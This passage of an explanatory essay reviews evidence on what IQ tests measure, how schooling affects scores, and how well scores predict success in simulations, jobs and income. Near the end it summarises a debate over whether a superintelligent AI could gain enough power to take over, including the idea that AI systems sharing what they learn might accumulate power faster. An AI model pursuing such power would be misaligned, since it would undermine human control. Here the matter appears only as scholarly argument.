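| Object Assembly | Puts together the pieces of a cut-up figure | 0% |

The first five clearly depend on words or schoolwork. Schools everywhere teach arithmetic, so arithmetic problems need few changes from country to country, and the measure therefore misses some of the influence of schooling.

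The most culture-bound subtests are among the best measures of g. Feingold (1982) reports that Vocabulary and Information each correlated in the mid 0.80s with the full IQ score on the original adult scale, though these correlations are slightly inflated because each subtest is part of the total. The two subtests' loadings on g ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 across four age groups. *What do vocabulary tests measure*, from the test publisher RIOT IQ, reports a loading of 0.74 for Vocabulary on a later edition, among the top three of 15 subtests. Kan and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole battery. The share of a subtest's items that were changed correlated with the share of its variance in common with g at 0.82 on the children's scale and 0.83 on the adult scale.

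Some of this may come from the method. Ten tests could all depend equally on a general factor, with a loading of 0.63, while the five verbal ones also share something else, such as how much people read. If the verbal tests correlate at 0.7 with each other and every other pair correlates at 0.4, the first principal component, which Kan and colleagues used for the Wechsler scales, gives the verbal tests loadings of 0.82 and the others 0.61. The verbal tests then look like much better measures of g only because reading affects all five.

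However, Kan and colleagues also analyzed the 42 tests from the Minnesota study of twins raised apart, using a hierarchical model with separate factors for verbal ability. Tests that depended on language, schoolwork or prior information still tended to load more on the general factor, with medium to large correlations. So the pattern seems to be real, though the Wechsler figures may exaggerate it.

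### Why a vocabulary test predicts reasoning

Vocabulary tests load highly on g, even though defining a word like "esoteric" takes hardly any reasoning if you already know it. The usual explanation is Raymond Cattell's investment hypothesis, which says that people acquire knowledge by reasoning, so what they know now reflects how well they reasoned in the past. Most people learn most of their words by working out what they mean from context, such as a remark or a sentence in a novel.

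A toy model shows how this works, and when it stops working. Suppose that each time Ann meets an unfamiliar word she has a 10% chance of working out its meaning, and that Ben has a 5% chance. If p is that chance and n is the number of times a person has met the word, then

chance of knowing the word = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If Ann and Ben have both met a word ten times, Ann has a 65% chance of knowing it and Ben has a 40% chance. On a test of 40 such words, she would get about 26 right and he would get about 16. The test ranks them correctly by their skill at inference, even though answering it requires none.

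Suppose that Ben reads twice as much as Ann and has met each word 20 times. His chance of knowing each one rises to 64%, and the two get nearly the same score. A vocabulary score is therefore good evidence of ability only among people who have had roughly similar exposure to the language. David Wechsler left vocabulary out of his first scale because he thought it might be unfair to illiterate people and to those who grew up with another language, but he later decided that it was an excellent measure of general intelligence.

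If knowledge reflects reasoning plus other influences such as education, as the investment hypothesis holds, then genetic differences should account for no more of the variation in knowledge than of the variation in reasoning. Kan and colleagues pooled 23 twin studies with 7,852 participants and found the reverse in adults, for whom the more culture-bound subtests tended to be more heritable (a correlation of 0.40). They suggest that people who think quickly end up in schools, jobs and social circles that demand more knowledge, which widens their lead. In the toy model, Ann would have a higher n as well as a higher p. Kan and colleagues could not test this explanation against its rivals, but it is consistent with Kievit and colleagues' finding that vocabulary and reasoning each help the other grow.

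### Ten words

Survey researchers have relied heavily on the link between vocabulary and intelligence. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, includes a vocabulary test called Wordsum. The interviewer hands the respondent a card with ten words, and for each one the respondent picks the closest in meaning from five options. Huang and Hauser (1996), in *Trends in Black-White Test Score Differentials*, trace the words to a test that the psychologist Thorndike developed in the 1940s, when pollsters wanted a very brief measure of intelligence.

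Huang and Hauser cite a correlation of 0.71 between Wordsum, a ten-word vocabulary test, and the Army General Classification Test, a much longer test for recruits. The median correlation between vocabulary tests and intelligence tests was higher, at 0.83, across 36 older studies. Wordsum's correlation is lower partly because the test is so short. Its reliability, the consistency of its items with each other, is only 0.71 among white respondents and 0.63 among Black respondents. Its correlation with eight items from the Wechsler Similarities subtest is about 0.40, or about 0.60 after correcting for the unreliability of both tests.

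A correlation of 0.71 is useless for judging an individual. If Wordsum predicts someone's IQ with that correlation, the typical error is

15 × √(1 − 0.71²) ≈ 10.6 points

so a person with a predicted IQ of 100 could easily have a true score of 80 or 120. In a survey of a thousand people, though, such errors largely cancel out, and the average should be accurate to within a point.

Errors that push everyone's score in the same direction don't cancel out. Huang and Hauser looked up the words in the Wordsum vocabulary test in counts of printed English made between 1921 and 1967, and found that their rank in frequency had stayed the same or fallen. They also checked whether one of the words had become easier after a large corporation used it as the name of a product line in the late 1970s, and it apparently had not. Dorius, Alwin and Pacheco (2016) tried to explain why Wordsum scores fell among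 Americans born after the 1940s, although scores on intelligence tests have generally risen over the past century. One explanation they tested is that the words had gone out of fashion.

If that is right, the test lacks measurement invariance between generations, so the same score doesn't indicate the same ability in both. A younger person could be just as good as an older one at inferring meanings but score lower because they have met the words less often. *The Psychometric Properties of the GSS Wordsum Vocabulary Test* (Malhotra, Krosnick and Haertel, 2007) also found that the test has too few words of medium difficulty.

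### Does the content of a test matter?

Spearman thought that the content of a test hardly mattered. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927) he called this principle the "indifference of the indicator". If you add up enough different tests, the parts specific to each one cancel out, whatever they are, and what remains is mostly g. For k tests that each have a loading of λ on g, and nothing else in common, the share of variance in the total score that is due to g is

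kλ² / (kλ² + 1 − λ²)

Ten good tests with loadings of 0.71 give 91%, and so do thirty mediocre ones with loadings of 0.5, even if the good tests involve words and the mediocre ones involve blocks.

Warne concludes that any task requiring mental effort, judgment or reasoning measures intelligence at least partly. He includes literacy tests, school achievement tests and many of the tests employers give job applicants, though he says some are much better measures than others. Repeating digits backwards is a better measure than repeating them forwards, and matrix items are better than both.

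He also includes college admissions tests such as the SAT. In 2004, Meredith Frey and Douglas Detterman studied 917 young Americans who had taken both the SAT and a military aptitude battery. They extracted g from the battery and found that it had a correlation of 0.82 with SAT scores, which is strong for a test that its makers did not present as a measure of intelligence. But the battery, like the SAT, tests vocabulary and mathematics, so the result can't separate reasoning from schooling.

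School achievement correlates strongly with g, even when the two are measured years apart. *Intelligence and educational achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007) reports on more than 70,000 English children who took an intelligence test at age 11 and national exams at 16. The correlation between g and a general factor of exam results was 0.81. The test at 11 accounted for 58.6% of the variance in mathematics results, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design. Among children with average g, 58% got at least five good passes, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation higher and 16% of those one standard deviation lower.

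These exams still measured something besides g. Girls had no advantage in g at 11, but five years later they did better than boys in every subject except physics, and 61% of them got the five good passes, against 50% of boys. Better verbal ability did not explain the gap. The study shows that early scores predict later achievement, but the children had already been at school for years when they took the first test, so it doesn't show that those scores were independent of schooling.

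Spearman's argument assumes that the tests share nothing but g. Thirty English vocabulary tests would also share a dependence on knowing English, and adding up the scores would not remove it. The argument also concerns differences among people with broadly similar backgrounds. A Finnish engineer who speaks no English would score terribly on all thirty tests, and her total would consistently reflect her lack of English rather than her g.

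### What a year of school does

Children with higher scores tend to stay in education longer, so the correlation between schooling and IQ doesn't prove that school raises IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets, with 615,812 people in total. They used only studies with one of three designs that try to get around the problem:

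- Some studies compare people who had similar scores when young but went on to different amounts of education. These give a gain of 1.2 IQ points per extra year.
- Some use changes in the law that forced children to stay at school longer. These give 2.1 points per year.
- Some use birthday cutoffs. Children born just before the date start school a year earlier than those born just after it, so researchers can separate the effect of a year at school from that of a year of age. These give 5.2 points.

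Changes in compulsory schooling laws are the most convincing evidence that schooling has lasting effects on IQ scores. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes the timing as essentially random. In data from more than 100,000 men who took an IQ test for military service at 19, each extra year of school raised scores by 3.7 points. Across all the studies of such laws, the gain showed no sign of fading by the age of 71. This evidence is limited because the laws affect only pupils who would otherwise have left school.

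The birthday studies give the largest effect, but they compare children in neighboring school years. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The method also assumes that the trend with age within one school year would continue smoothly into the next.

The studies that control for early scores can mistake measurement error for an effect of education. Suppose two children both score 110 at age 11 and only one goes to university. Luck affects every test score, and the future student is more likely to be the one who scored below their true ability. When both take another test as adults, the student is likely to score higher even if university contributed nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises the possibility that higher education has no effect on intelligence. Even without correcting for measurement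 error, the estimated gain in these studies falls from about 2.2 points per year of education at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83.

Ordinary schooling seems to raise test scores by a point or more per year, at least up to the end of compulsory education. That is too little for differences in years of schooling to explain most of the variation in IQ. Suppose that time in education varies among adults with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, and that each year adds 2 points. Schooling would then produce a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 15 for IQ as a whole, and so account for about 11% of the variance (25/225). This calculation assumes that the gains add up evenly over the years, which nobody has properly tested, and it ignores differences in school quality. It also leaves out any benefit that everyone gets from schooling. If every child in a country learns to read, reading could raise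 all their scores enormously without creating any differences among them.

### Tests without words

There is good evidence that intelligence tests measure more than language. In a matrix test, people complete patterns of shapes. The test contains no words beyond the instructions and nothing that a school teaches directly, yet people who do well on it also tend to do well on verbal tests and to rank in nearly the same order on g. Frey and Detterman gave university students a difficult matrix test and found a correlation of 0.48 with their SAT scores, or 0.72 after correcting for university students being more alike in ability than people in general. This correlation would be hard to explain if SAT scores reflected only command of English.

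The correlations above 0.95 between the g factors of different test batteries are often cited to support the reply, but they support it less than they seem to. They mostly come from batteries that combine verbal questions with questions about shapes, so they don't show that a purely nonverbal battery would give the same g.

Schooling also affects scores on wordless tests. In the birthday studies, a year of school raised scores on fluid tests by 5.1 points and on crystallized tests by 5.4, and the difference was not significant. The laws that extended schooling raised fluid scores by 2.3 points a year. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that schooling improved working memory and both fluid and crystallized ability in 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. The review *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that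 pupils may pick up better strategies and test-taking skills, or that lessons exercise memory and reasoning more than what pupils would otherwise be doing. Schooling still has a larger effect on the skills that schools teach. In the birthday studies, scores rose by 6.2 points on achievement tests, such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 points on other tests.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not establish whether school raises g or only separate skills, because nearly all the studies they reviewed analyzed individual tests. If it raises only separate skills, a year of school could add points to a matrix score without making someone any better at the other things that matrix scores usually predict.

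### What both kinds of test leave out

Verbal and matrix tests differ much less from each other than either differs from running a business or a military campaign. On both kinds of test, someone else has chosen the goal, and the test-taker never has to decide which problem deserves attention. The owner of a failing restaurant, by contrast, must first work out whether the trouble is the food, the rent or a new competitor across the street, and may be best off leaving the business.

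Most IQ test items take seconds or minutes, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. In work that lasts several weeks, mistakes accumulate. If a business owner signs a bad lease in March, she has less money to advertise in April. She has to notice when a plan is going wrong, revise it and keep track of what she has promised to whom, and short, separate puzzles require almost none of this.

Nobody works against a person taking an IQ test. The missing piece of a matrix puzzle stays the same however good she is at finding it. If she runs a restaurant and lowers her prices, a competitor can lower his own, spread rumors or poach her chef, so she has to predict someone who is also predicting her. The definition of intelligence that Gottfredson drafted mentions planning, but planning against a thinking opponent is very different from planning how to copy a pattern with blocks.

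The scores may still be relevant to tasks that the tests don't include. A vocabulary test doesn't test reasoning directly, but it predicts reasoning ability because of how people learn words. A test might similarly predict success in business without including any business tasks.

Vocabulary is useful indirect evidence of how quickly people learn only if their exposure to text is limited. Someone who reads and hears 20,000 words a day will have taken in about 150 million by the age of 20. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, including much of everything people have ever written. In 10 trillion words of similar text, a word that the 20-year-old has met ten times would appear more than 600,000 times. In the toy model, even a learner with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working out the word at each encounter would be practically certain to know it. After that much reading, Ann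 and Ben would both get full marks, and we couldn't tell from their scores which of them was quicker.

A language model with a perfect vocabulary score might be very good or very bad at working out unfamiliar ideas, because a slow learner with that much to read would get the same score. The same is true of general knowledge tests and any other test whose answers are in the training text. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, make this criticism of most language model benchmarks and use abstract logic problems instead.

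## Do people with higher scores get better results in the world?

To find out whether intelligence tests predict success at the kinds of task they leave out, psychologists have to measure how well people steer events toward a goal. The closest laboratory measure so far is the microworld, a computer simulation in which a person must manage a complex system, such as a town or factory, to reach a goal.

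### Running a town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began using microworlds in the 1970s. He complained that standard intelligence tests measure only whether people are quick and accurate at fairly simple tasks. In Lohhausen, his best-known microworld, each player spent about ten hours as mayor of a small town over ten simulated years. The simulated town had more than 2,000 variables, according to Dörner and Funke (2017) in *Complex Problem Solving*.

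*Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, Dörner's 1983 lecture about thinking in uncertain and complex situations, describes the task. New mayors learned, among other things, that youth unemployment was high, the swimming pool needed new tiles and transport links were poor. They had no list of options but could ask for any information they wanted. The experimenters entered their decisions into the computer, which worked out the consequences. The researchers tracked the town's capital, production and unemployment, the number of people looking for a home, and residents' satisfaction.

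Successful mayors decided what a vague goal such as "more livable" meant and kept similar priorities from one session to the next. Unsuccessful mayors tackled whatever looked worst and dropped it as soon as something else looked worse. As the game went on, the successful ones asked fewer but more detailed questions and backed up each main decision with several supporting ones. Across Dörner's simulations, the worst players tended to lash out or avoid the task. Some responded to a fall in factory production by threatening to execute workers for "sabotage", and others developed headaches or forgot their appointments.

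Dörner concluded that intelligence did not account for the difference between good and bad players, and neither did education. Dörner and Funke write that success in Lohhausen depended on staying calm and on switching easily between analyzing details and looking at the whole situation.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Failure may have caused the panic, since a mayor whose town is going bankrupt has good reason to be upset. The scoring is also doubtful. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, point out that when goals are vague, an objective score may not match what the player was trying to do. A mayor who spent the town's capital on housing might have done very well by her own ranking of outcomes. Each player also governed only once, so a few unlucky early decisions could have skewed the result.

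### The shirt factory

Most later studies used smaller microworlds, especially Tailorshop, in which the player runs a shirt factory. *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making* (Danner, Hagemann and colleagues, 2011) describes a version with 24 variables. The player can see 21 of them and set 12 directly. Players hire workers, buy machines and material, set the price of a shirt and decide how much to spend on advertising. Every decision has side effects. Higher wages raise production by motivating the workers, but they also raise the company's costs.

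Players usually get six months to explore and then twelve months to make the company as valuable as they can, and most do badly. In *Beyond IQ*, Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011) tested 173 employees of companies around Heidelberg. On their first attempt, these players increased the company's value in fewer than three of the eleven months that counted, on average.

How good a player looks depends on how researchers score the game. Danner and colleagues had 158 employees play Tailorshop and take a matrix test. The sum of the monthly changes in the company's value correlated at 0.19 with the matrix test, while the number of months in which the value rose correlated at 0.31. When they trimmed the most extreme changes, which came from seven players, the sum correlated at 0.38. The first two game scores correlated at only 0.13 with each other.

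Early studies of microworlds often found correlations with IQ close to zero, and some psychologists concluded that managing a complex system takes a separate ability. Süß and Kretzschmar have a duller explanation. In most of those studies people played only once, and one game is a poor measure of anybody. Unreliable measures shrink a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the game)

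In *Beyond IQ*, Danner and colleagues estimated the reliability of a single game of Tailorshop at 0.52 on one occasion and 0.42 on another. If the true correlation between intelligence and skill at the game were 0.5, and the reliabilities were 0.9 for the intelligence test and 0.4 for the game, researchers would see a correlation of about 0.3 (0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4)). A study with 40 players would find no statistically significant correlation more than half the time.

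The obvious remedy is to let people play more than once. Süß and Kretzschmar report a 1990 study in which 137 Berlin high school students ran two simulated shirt factories, each for a simulated year and with different starting conditions. Their results in the two games correlated at 0.67. The combined score correlated at 0.34 with reasoning but only 0.22 with overall intelligence, because the overall measure also covered memory and mental speed, which hardly affected the factories' results.

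### What a correlation of 0.43 means

*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies of microworlds and similar tasks, with 60 separate samples and 13,740 people. The average correlation between performance on these tasks and intelligence was 0.43.

Take someone who scores two standard deviations above average on intelligence tests, which is an IQ of 130 and beats about 98% of people. With a correlation of 0.43, her expected result at steering a simulation is

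2 × 0.43 = 0.86

standard deviations above average, which beats about 80% of people. The scatter around that expectation has a standard deviation of

√(1 − 0.43²) ≈ 0.90

compared with 1 for people in general, so knowing her IQ narrows the range of likely results by only a tenth. If both measures follow the normal curve, about one in six people with an IQ of 130 would steer worse than the average person. If we picked two people at random, the one with the higher test score would get the better result about 64% of the time.

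A correlation of 0.43 rules out Dörner's claim that intelligence makes no difference to this sort of task, but it is too weak for an IQ score to stand in for skill at steering. Psychologists still disagree about whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Simple and complicated simulations

The average combines very different results for different kinds of simulation. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* (Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell, 2017) reports that, in the meta-analysis, the correlation with intelligence was 0.34 for simulations with many variables, such as Tailorshop, and 0.59 for the simplest ones.

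MicroDYN is the most widely used of the simple tests. Each item has two or three inputs, a similar number of outputs and a few linear equations connecting them. A player might have three kinds of handball training, labeled only A, B and C, and must find out what each does for the team. She experiments for a few minutes, draws a diagram of what affects what, and then has four moves to reach a target. If she raises A by one unit while leaving B and C alone, any change in the outputs that would not have happened anyway must come from A. She can work out the whole system by doing the same for B and C.

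Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, argue that varying one thing at a time is enough to solve practically every item in MicroDYN. In one study, use of this strategy correlated at 0.97 with how much people learned about the systems. Funke and his colleagues think MicroDYN measures a mixture of intelligence and scientific method, and they doubt that a consultant could restructure a company by changing one thing at a time. Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving*, add that the items contain no conflicting goals and that players see how the system works before they have to control it. If a simulation resembles a reasoning test this closely, we should expect its scores to correlate highly with scores on reasoning tests.

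In *Sometimes More is Too Much*, Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2017) defend the simple tests by replying that the items of a matrix test also resemble each other, and nobody dismisses matrix tests for that reason. They add that after 30 years, researchers still have no agreed way to run or score Tailorshop. In their earlier comparison, Tailorshop correlated at only 0.24 with reasoning. Funke and his coauthors blamed this on the scoring, which treated the months of a single game as independent. Greiff and colleagues answered that they had followed the scoring advice in a paper Funke had coauthored.

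They are right about the state of Tailorshop, but wrong to say that playing it repeatedly is not feasible, since the Berlin students did so in 1990. Funke and his coauthors seem right about what MicroDYN leaves out. So 0.59 probably overstates how well tests predict steering in messy situations, and 0.34 probably understates it, because single games are unreliable measures. If the tests had a reliability of 0.9 and the games 0.5, the formula above would turn 0.34 into a true correlation of about 0.5.

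Some estimates are much higher. In *Beyond IQ*, Danner and colleagues had employees take two intelligence tests and play two simulations, Tailorshop and a space flight, on two occasions each. Using a statistical model, they estimated a correlation of 0.86 between what the two tests had in common and what the two simulations had in common. The match with the 0.86 standard deviations above is a coincidence.

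Someone could take this to mean that intelligence and steering are almost the same thing. However, only about a third of the differences in Tailorshop results reflected whatever the two simulations had in common. The rest came from chance or from skill at running shirt factories in particular. Even a perfect intelligence test would therefore have a correlation of only about

0.86 × √0.36 ≈ 0.52

with one game of Tailorshop. People always steer some particular thing, such as a restaurant or an army, so the lower figure is the more useful one for predicting how they will do. Süß and Kretzschmar also cite a study in which results on three realistic simulations correlated with each other at only 0.22 to 0.38. A person who does well with the shirt factory may be mediocre at running a power plant.

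### Knowing the business

Süß and Kretzschmar report that in the Berlin study, the best single predictor of success was students' knowledge of the simulation, ahead of any kind of intelligence. Before running their factories, the students answered questions about how the simulation worked, such as which variables affected which others. Their scores had a correlation of 0.51 with their results. General knowledge of economics also predicted success, with a correlation of 0.36. Once the researchers took both kinds of knowledge into account, reasoning had no significant effect of its own.

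Reasoning still helped indirectly, because students who reasoned well knew more about the factory, and that knowledge made them better managers. This is the pattern Cattell's investment hypothesis describes, except that the outcome here is profit rather than vocabulary. In a second study, 152 university students managed a simulated forest whose trees and pests had invented names, so that knowing about real forests would not help much. Success there also correlated with reasoning (0.34), but not significantly with knowledge of real forestry.

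Kyllonen and colleagues describe an experiment by Goode and Beckmann in which some players learned in advance how the parts of a system affected each other, and others had to find out. Fluid ability was closely related to success in the first group but only weakly in the second. *The fuzzy relationship of intelligence and problem solving in computer simulations* (2002) reports that the correlation rises with knowledge at first, then falls once people know so much that the problem has become routine. An intelligence test seems to predict success best when someone knows enough to reason about the problem but not enough to solve it by habit.

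### Clever people with bad judgment

Microworlds measure results, but we can also ask whether people with high scores avoid the errors that lead to bad results. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have long argued that intelligence tests leave out much of good thinking. They define rationality as choosing actions that suit one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) gives the example of a bat and a ball that together cost £1.10, where the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people, including large numbers of students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT, say the ball costs 10 pence, but the correct answer is 5 pence.

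Another example is a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 1 ill person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. Most people say the chance is 95%. Stanovich and West report that scores on many tasks of this general kind correlate with intelligence at only about 0.20 to 0.35.

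These correlations come from single tasks given mainly to university students, who differ less in ability than people in general. The full test of rational thinking that Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak built had a correlation of 0.695 with a short set of analogies and vocabulary questions, so the two shared about 48% of their variance. In his review of *The Rationality Quotient*, the book that presented the test, Ritchie suggested that the attack on intelligence testing was weak.

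Both results can be right. Suppose that twenty rationality tasks each correlate at 0.3 with IQ and at 0.15 with one another. The correlation between IQ and the total score is

(20 × 0.3) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.15) ≈ 0.68

because the peculiarities of each task largely cancel out. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found a lower correlation of 0.54 among 331 people, using a model that allowed for measurement error. People with high IQs are clearly more rational on average, but many are much less rational than their scores would suggest.

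The biggest exception is the tendency to favor one's own side when judging evidence, which psychologists call myside bias. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) describes an experiment with American students. One group read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the people in the other vehicle in a crash, and 78% wanted the United States to ban it. Another group read the same statistics about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high intelligence scores showed as much bias as the others.

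Intelligence helps people reason when they are warned to set their opinions aside. In a logic puzzle, for example, people may be told to assume that everything people smoke is healthy, then asked whether it follows that cigarettes are healthy. More intelligent people are more likely to answer correctly that it does. In ordinary life nobody gives such a warning, and a highly intelligent manager may be as slow as anyone else to see that her favorite project is failing.

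### Jobs

Employers have compared test scores with job performance for about a century. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation at 0.51, and this became the standard figure. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31.

The two estimates differ mainly because of a statistical correction. If a firm hires only applicants with high scores, its workers differ less in ability than the applicants did. This hides part of the relationship between scores and job performance, so researchers adjust the correlation upward. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had exaggerated the correlation by making large adjustments to studies of existing staff. Many of these workers had been hired without taking the test, so their scores varied about as much as those of applicants. At the newer estimate of 0.31, the worker with the higher score performs better in about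 60% of pairs, compared with 67% at the earlier estimate of 0.51. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, predicted performance better than intelligence tests did, with a correlation of 0.42.

Most of these studies measure performance by asking supervisors, who may reward charm or obedience as well as results. They also compare each worker with others in the same job. In *Beyond IQ*, Danner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between intelligence and supervisors' ratings among the Heidelberg employees, who worked for many different companies. A journalist with an IQ of 130 may get a lower rating than a stockbroker with an IQ of 100 because their bosses have different standards. Skill at the simulations had a correlation of 0.25 with the ratings. An earlier study of 73 German police officers, which they cite, found a correlation of 0.37, or 0.29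 after controlling for intelligence. Such simulations may therefore measure something useful that intelligence tests miss, although both samples are small.

### Money and high office

Intelligence appears to predict social position better than it predicts bosses' opinions. *Beyond IQ* reports a correlation of 0.78 between intelligence and a combined measure of income, education and self-rated social status. This figure should be read with caution, because the measure includes education, and schools and universities select people partly by tests. In the scoring study, which drew on employees from the same area, Danner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between matrix scores and income alone.

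Sweden has much better data, because for decades nearly all its young men took an intelligence test for military service. In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues matched the scores of about 59,000 men with their later earnings. Average scores rose steeply with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then leveled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

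In 2018 Renée Adams and colleagues used the same kind of test to study chief executives, with data on more than a million men. The median head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, or an IQ of about 114. He was in the top 5% on a measure combining cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's assessment of traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Out of a million men, 170,000 would score at least as well as he did on the cognitive test, but very few of them will ever run a large company.

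We might expect the most successful people in a country to be far cleverer than that if intelligence mattered much. But a modest correlation predicts roughly this result. Suppose that career success follows a normal curve and correlates with intelligence at 0.31. The most successful 1 in 1,000 are on average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in success, so their expected intelligence is

3.4 × 0.31 ≈ 1.05

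standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 116. The chief executives fit a straight-line relationship in which many other things matter as well. The leveling off in Keuschnigg's data does not fit one, because a straight line would keep rising. Inheritance, luck and the tendency of early success to bring more success could all flatten it. So could the choices of able people who would rather be professors than bankers, since income measures steering only for people whose goal is money.

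In the 1920s the American psychologist Lewis Terman began a long-term study of about 1,500 children in California, most of them with IQs of at least 135. As adults they did very well on average, but none won a Nobel Prize. Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who were tested as boys but scored too low to be selected, each later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

A more recent project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, gave the SAT to 12- and 13-year-olds. About four decades later, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell followed up 1,650 of those who had scored in the top 1% for mathematics. Around 4% had tenure at a major research university, 2% were senior executives at well-known companies, and the group as a whole held 681 patents. Among 320 children who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, 44% had doctorates by age 38, compared with about 2% of Americans.

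These large advantages show that differences in ability still matter far above the average. They are greatest in research, where the work most resembles the tests and universities use similar tests to decide whom to admit. But the great majority of these people ended up in comfortable professional jobs rather than positions of power.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Several critics of AI risk arguments conclude that intelligence brings only limited power. In a 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had noted that a fairly small increase in brain size helped to make humans dominant. Davis replied that the much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligent machine might be to us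 as a human is to a mouse, or only as an elephant is to a mouse.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in a 2022 essay that humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. She imagined Alice, a Stone Age genius who may spend her day trying to get a pot of water, and Bob, an ordinary American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes mostly from other people's intelligence. In a 2023 exchange, the political writer Richard Hanania also doubted how much power intelligence brings, and the psychologist Steven Pinker objected to treating it as a magical potion. Patel's essay about powerful and powerless people makes a similar argument.

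The human data seem to strongly support these critics. If the correlation of 0.43 held at any distance from the average, a mind ten standard deviations above the human mean would be 4.3 standard deviations above average at steering. Nearly 70,000 people worldwide, about one in 100,000, are already that good, and they have not taken over the world.

This calculation assumes that the machine would be average in everything else that affects steering. Among humans, the rest of the variation comes from knowledge, calm, persistence, social skill, money and luck. A machine could have far more knowledge than any person and never get tired, or it could fail because it lacks persistence. The calculation also assumes an IQ of 250, a rank that no human holds.

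The correlation between intelligence and success can also be low when success depends strongly on intelligence. Schoppek and Fischer simulated people whose probability of solving a problem depended only on their motivation and intelligence. Each person had to begin four mental processes, with a probability that depended on motivation, and complete them, with a probability that depended on intelligence. Motivation and intelligence together accounted for only 17% of the variance in success, because each step involved so much chance. Yet a simulated person who could not complete any of the processes would fail every time.

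Defenders of AI risk arguments reply that differences among humans reveal little about the gap between species. Yudkowsky has argued that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. On this view, a chief executive may be no cleverer than her accountant, even though running a company takes more intelligence than any chimpanzee has.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers the limits of machines directly from Swedish salaries, but it does not prove the opposite. Humans differ from chimpanzees not only in reasoning but also in language, hands and the ability to learn from each other, and we have only one example of a species that took over the planet. Davis's elephant example shows that the comparison also depends on which species we pick.

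The defenders' second answer is that groups gain more from ability than individuals do. The economist Garett Jones argues in his 2015 book *Hive Mind* that the link between a country's average test score and its prosperity is about six times as strong as the link between a person's score and their pay. Able people invent things that everyone can use, and they may also be more patient and cooperative. The comparison is shaky because many national averages come from small or unrepresentative samples. Wealth also raises test scores through better schools and healthier children, so it must account for some of the link between scores and prosperity.

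The point holds without those numbers, because a person's salary leaves out most of what their ideas do for other people. It also means that Grace's argument could support the opposite conclusion. If human power comes from sharing and accumulating discoveries, then AI systems that can copy what they learn to each other might gain power in the same way, and faster. The important skill would then be the ability of many minds to build on each other's work, which neither an IQ test nor a one-player shirt factory measures.

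## What does an intelligence test score mean when a machine earns it?

More than twenty years ago, a computer program of about 960 lines got roughly average scores on a dozen IQ tests. It began as an undergraduate project. Because it could only answer a few kinds of test question, we can infer much less from its scores than from the same scores earned by a person.

### A program that passed

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program that searched each question for keywords to identify its type. If it found "what" or "which" together with "number" or "sequence", it treated the question as a number series and tried a short list of patterns, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, or adding the two previous terms. Given 3, 6, 12, 24, it would find that each number is double the last and answer 48. Some word puzzles ask for two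 letters that end one word and begin another, as in "wi__" and "__nt". For these, the program searched a list of 25,143 words until it found a pair that worked, such as "wide" and "dent".

The program couldn't handle pictures, directions or odd-one-out questions, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the credit that guessing would earn on average, which is a fifth of a mark for a question with five options. They also retyped most of the questions in a format it could read.

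The program's scores on the twelve tests ranged from 59 to 112.5, with an average of 96. That average depends heavily on the eight tests taken from a puzzle book by Hans Eysenck, on which the program averaged about 106. On the other four, which came from websites, it averaged 78. None of the twelve was a professional test like the Wechsler scales, which include a task with colored blocks that the program could not have attempted.

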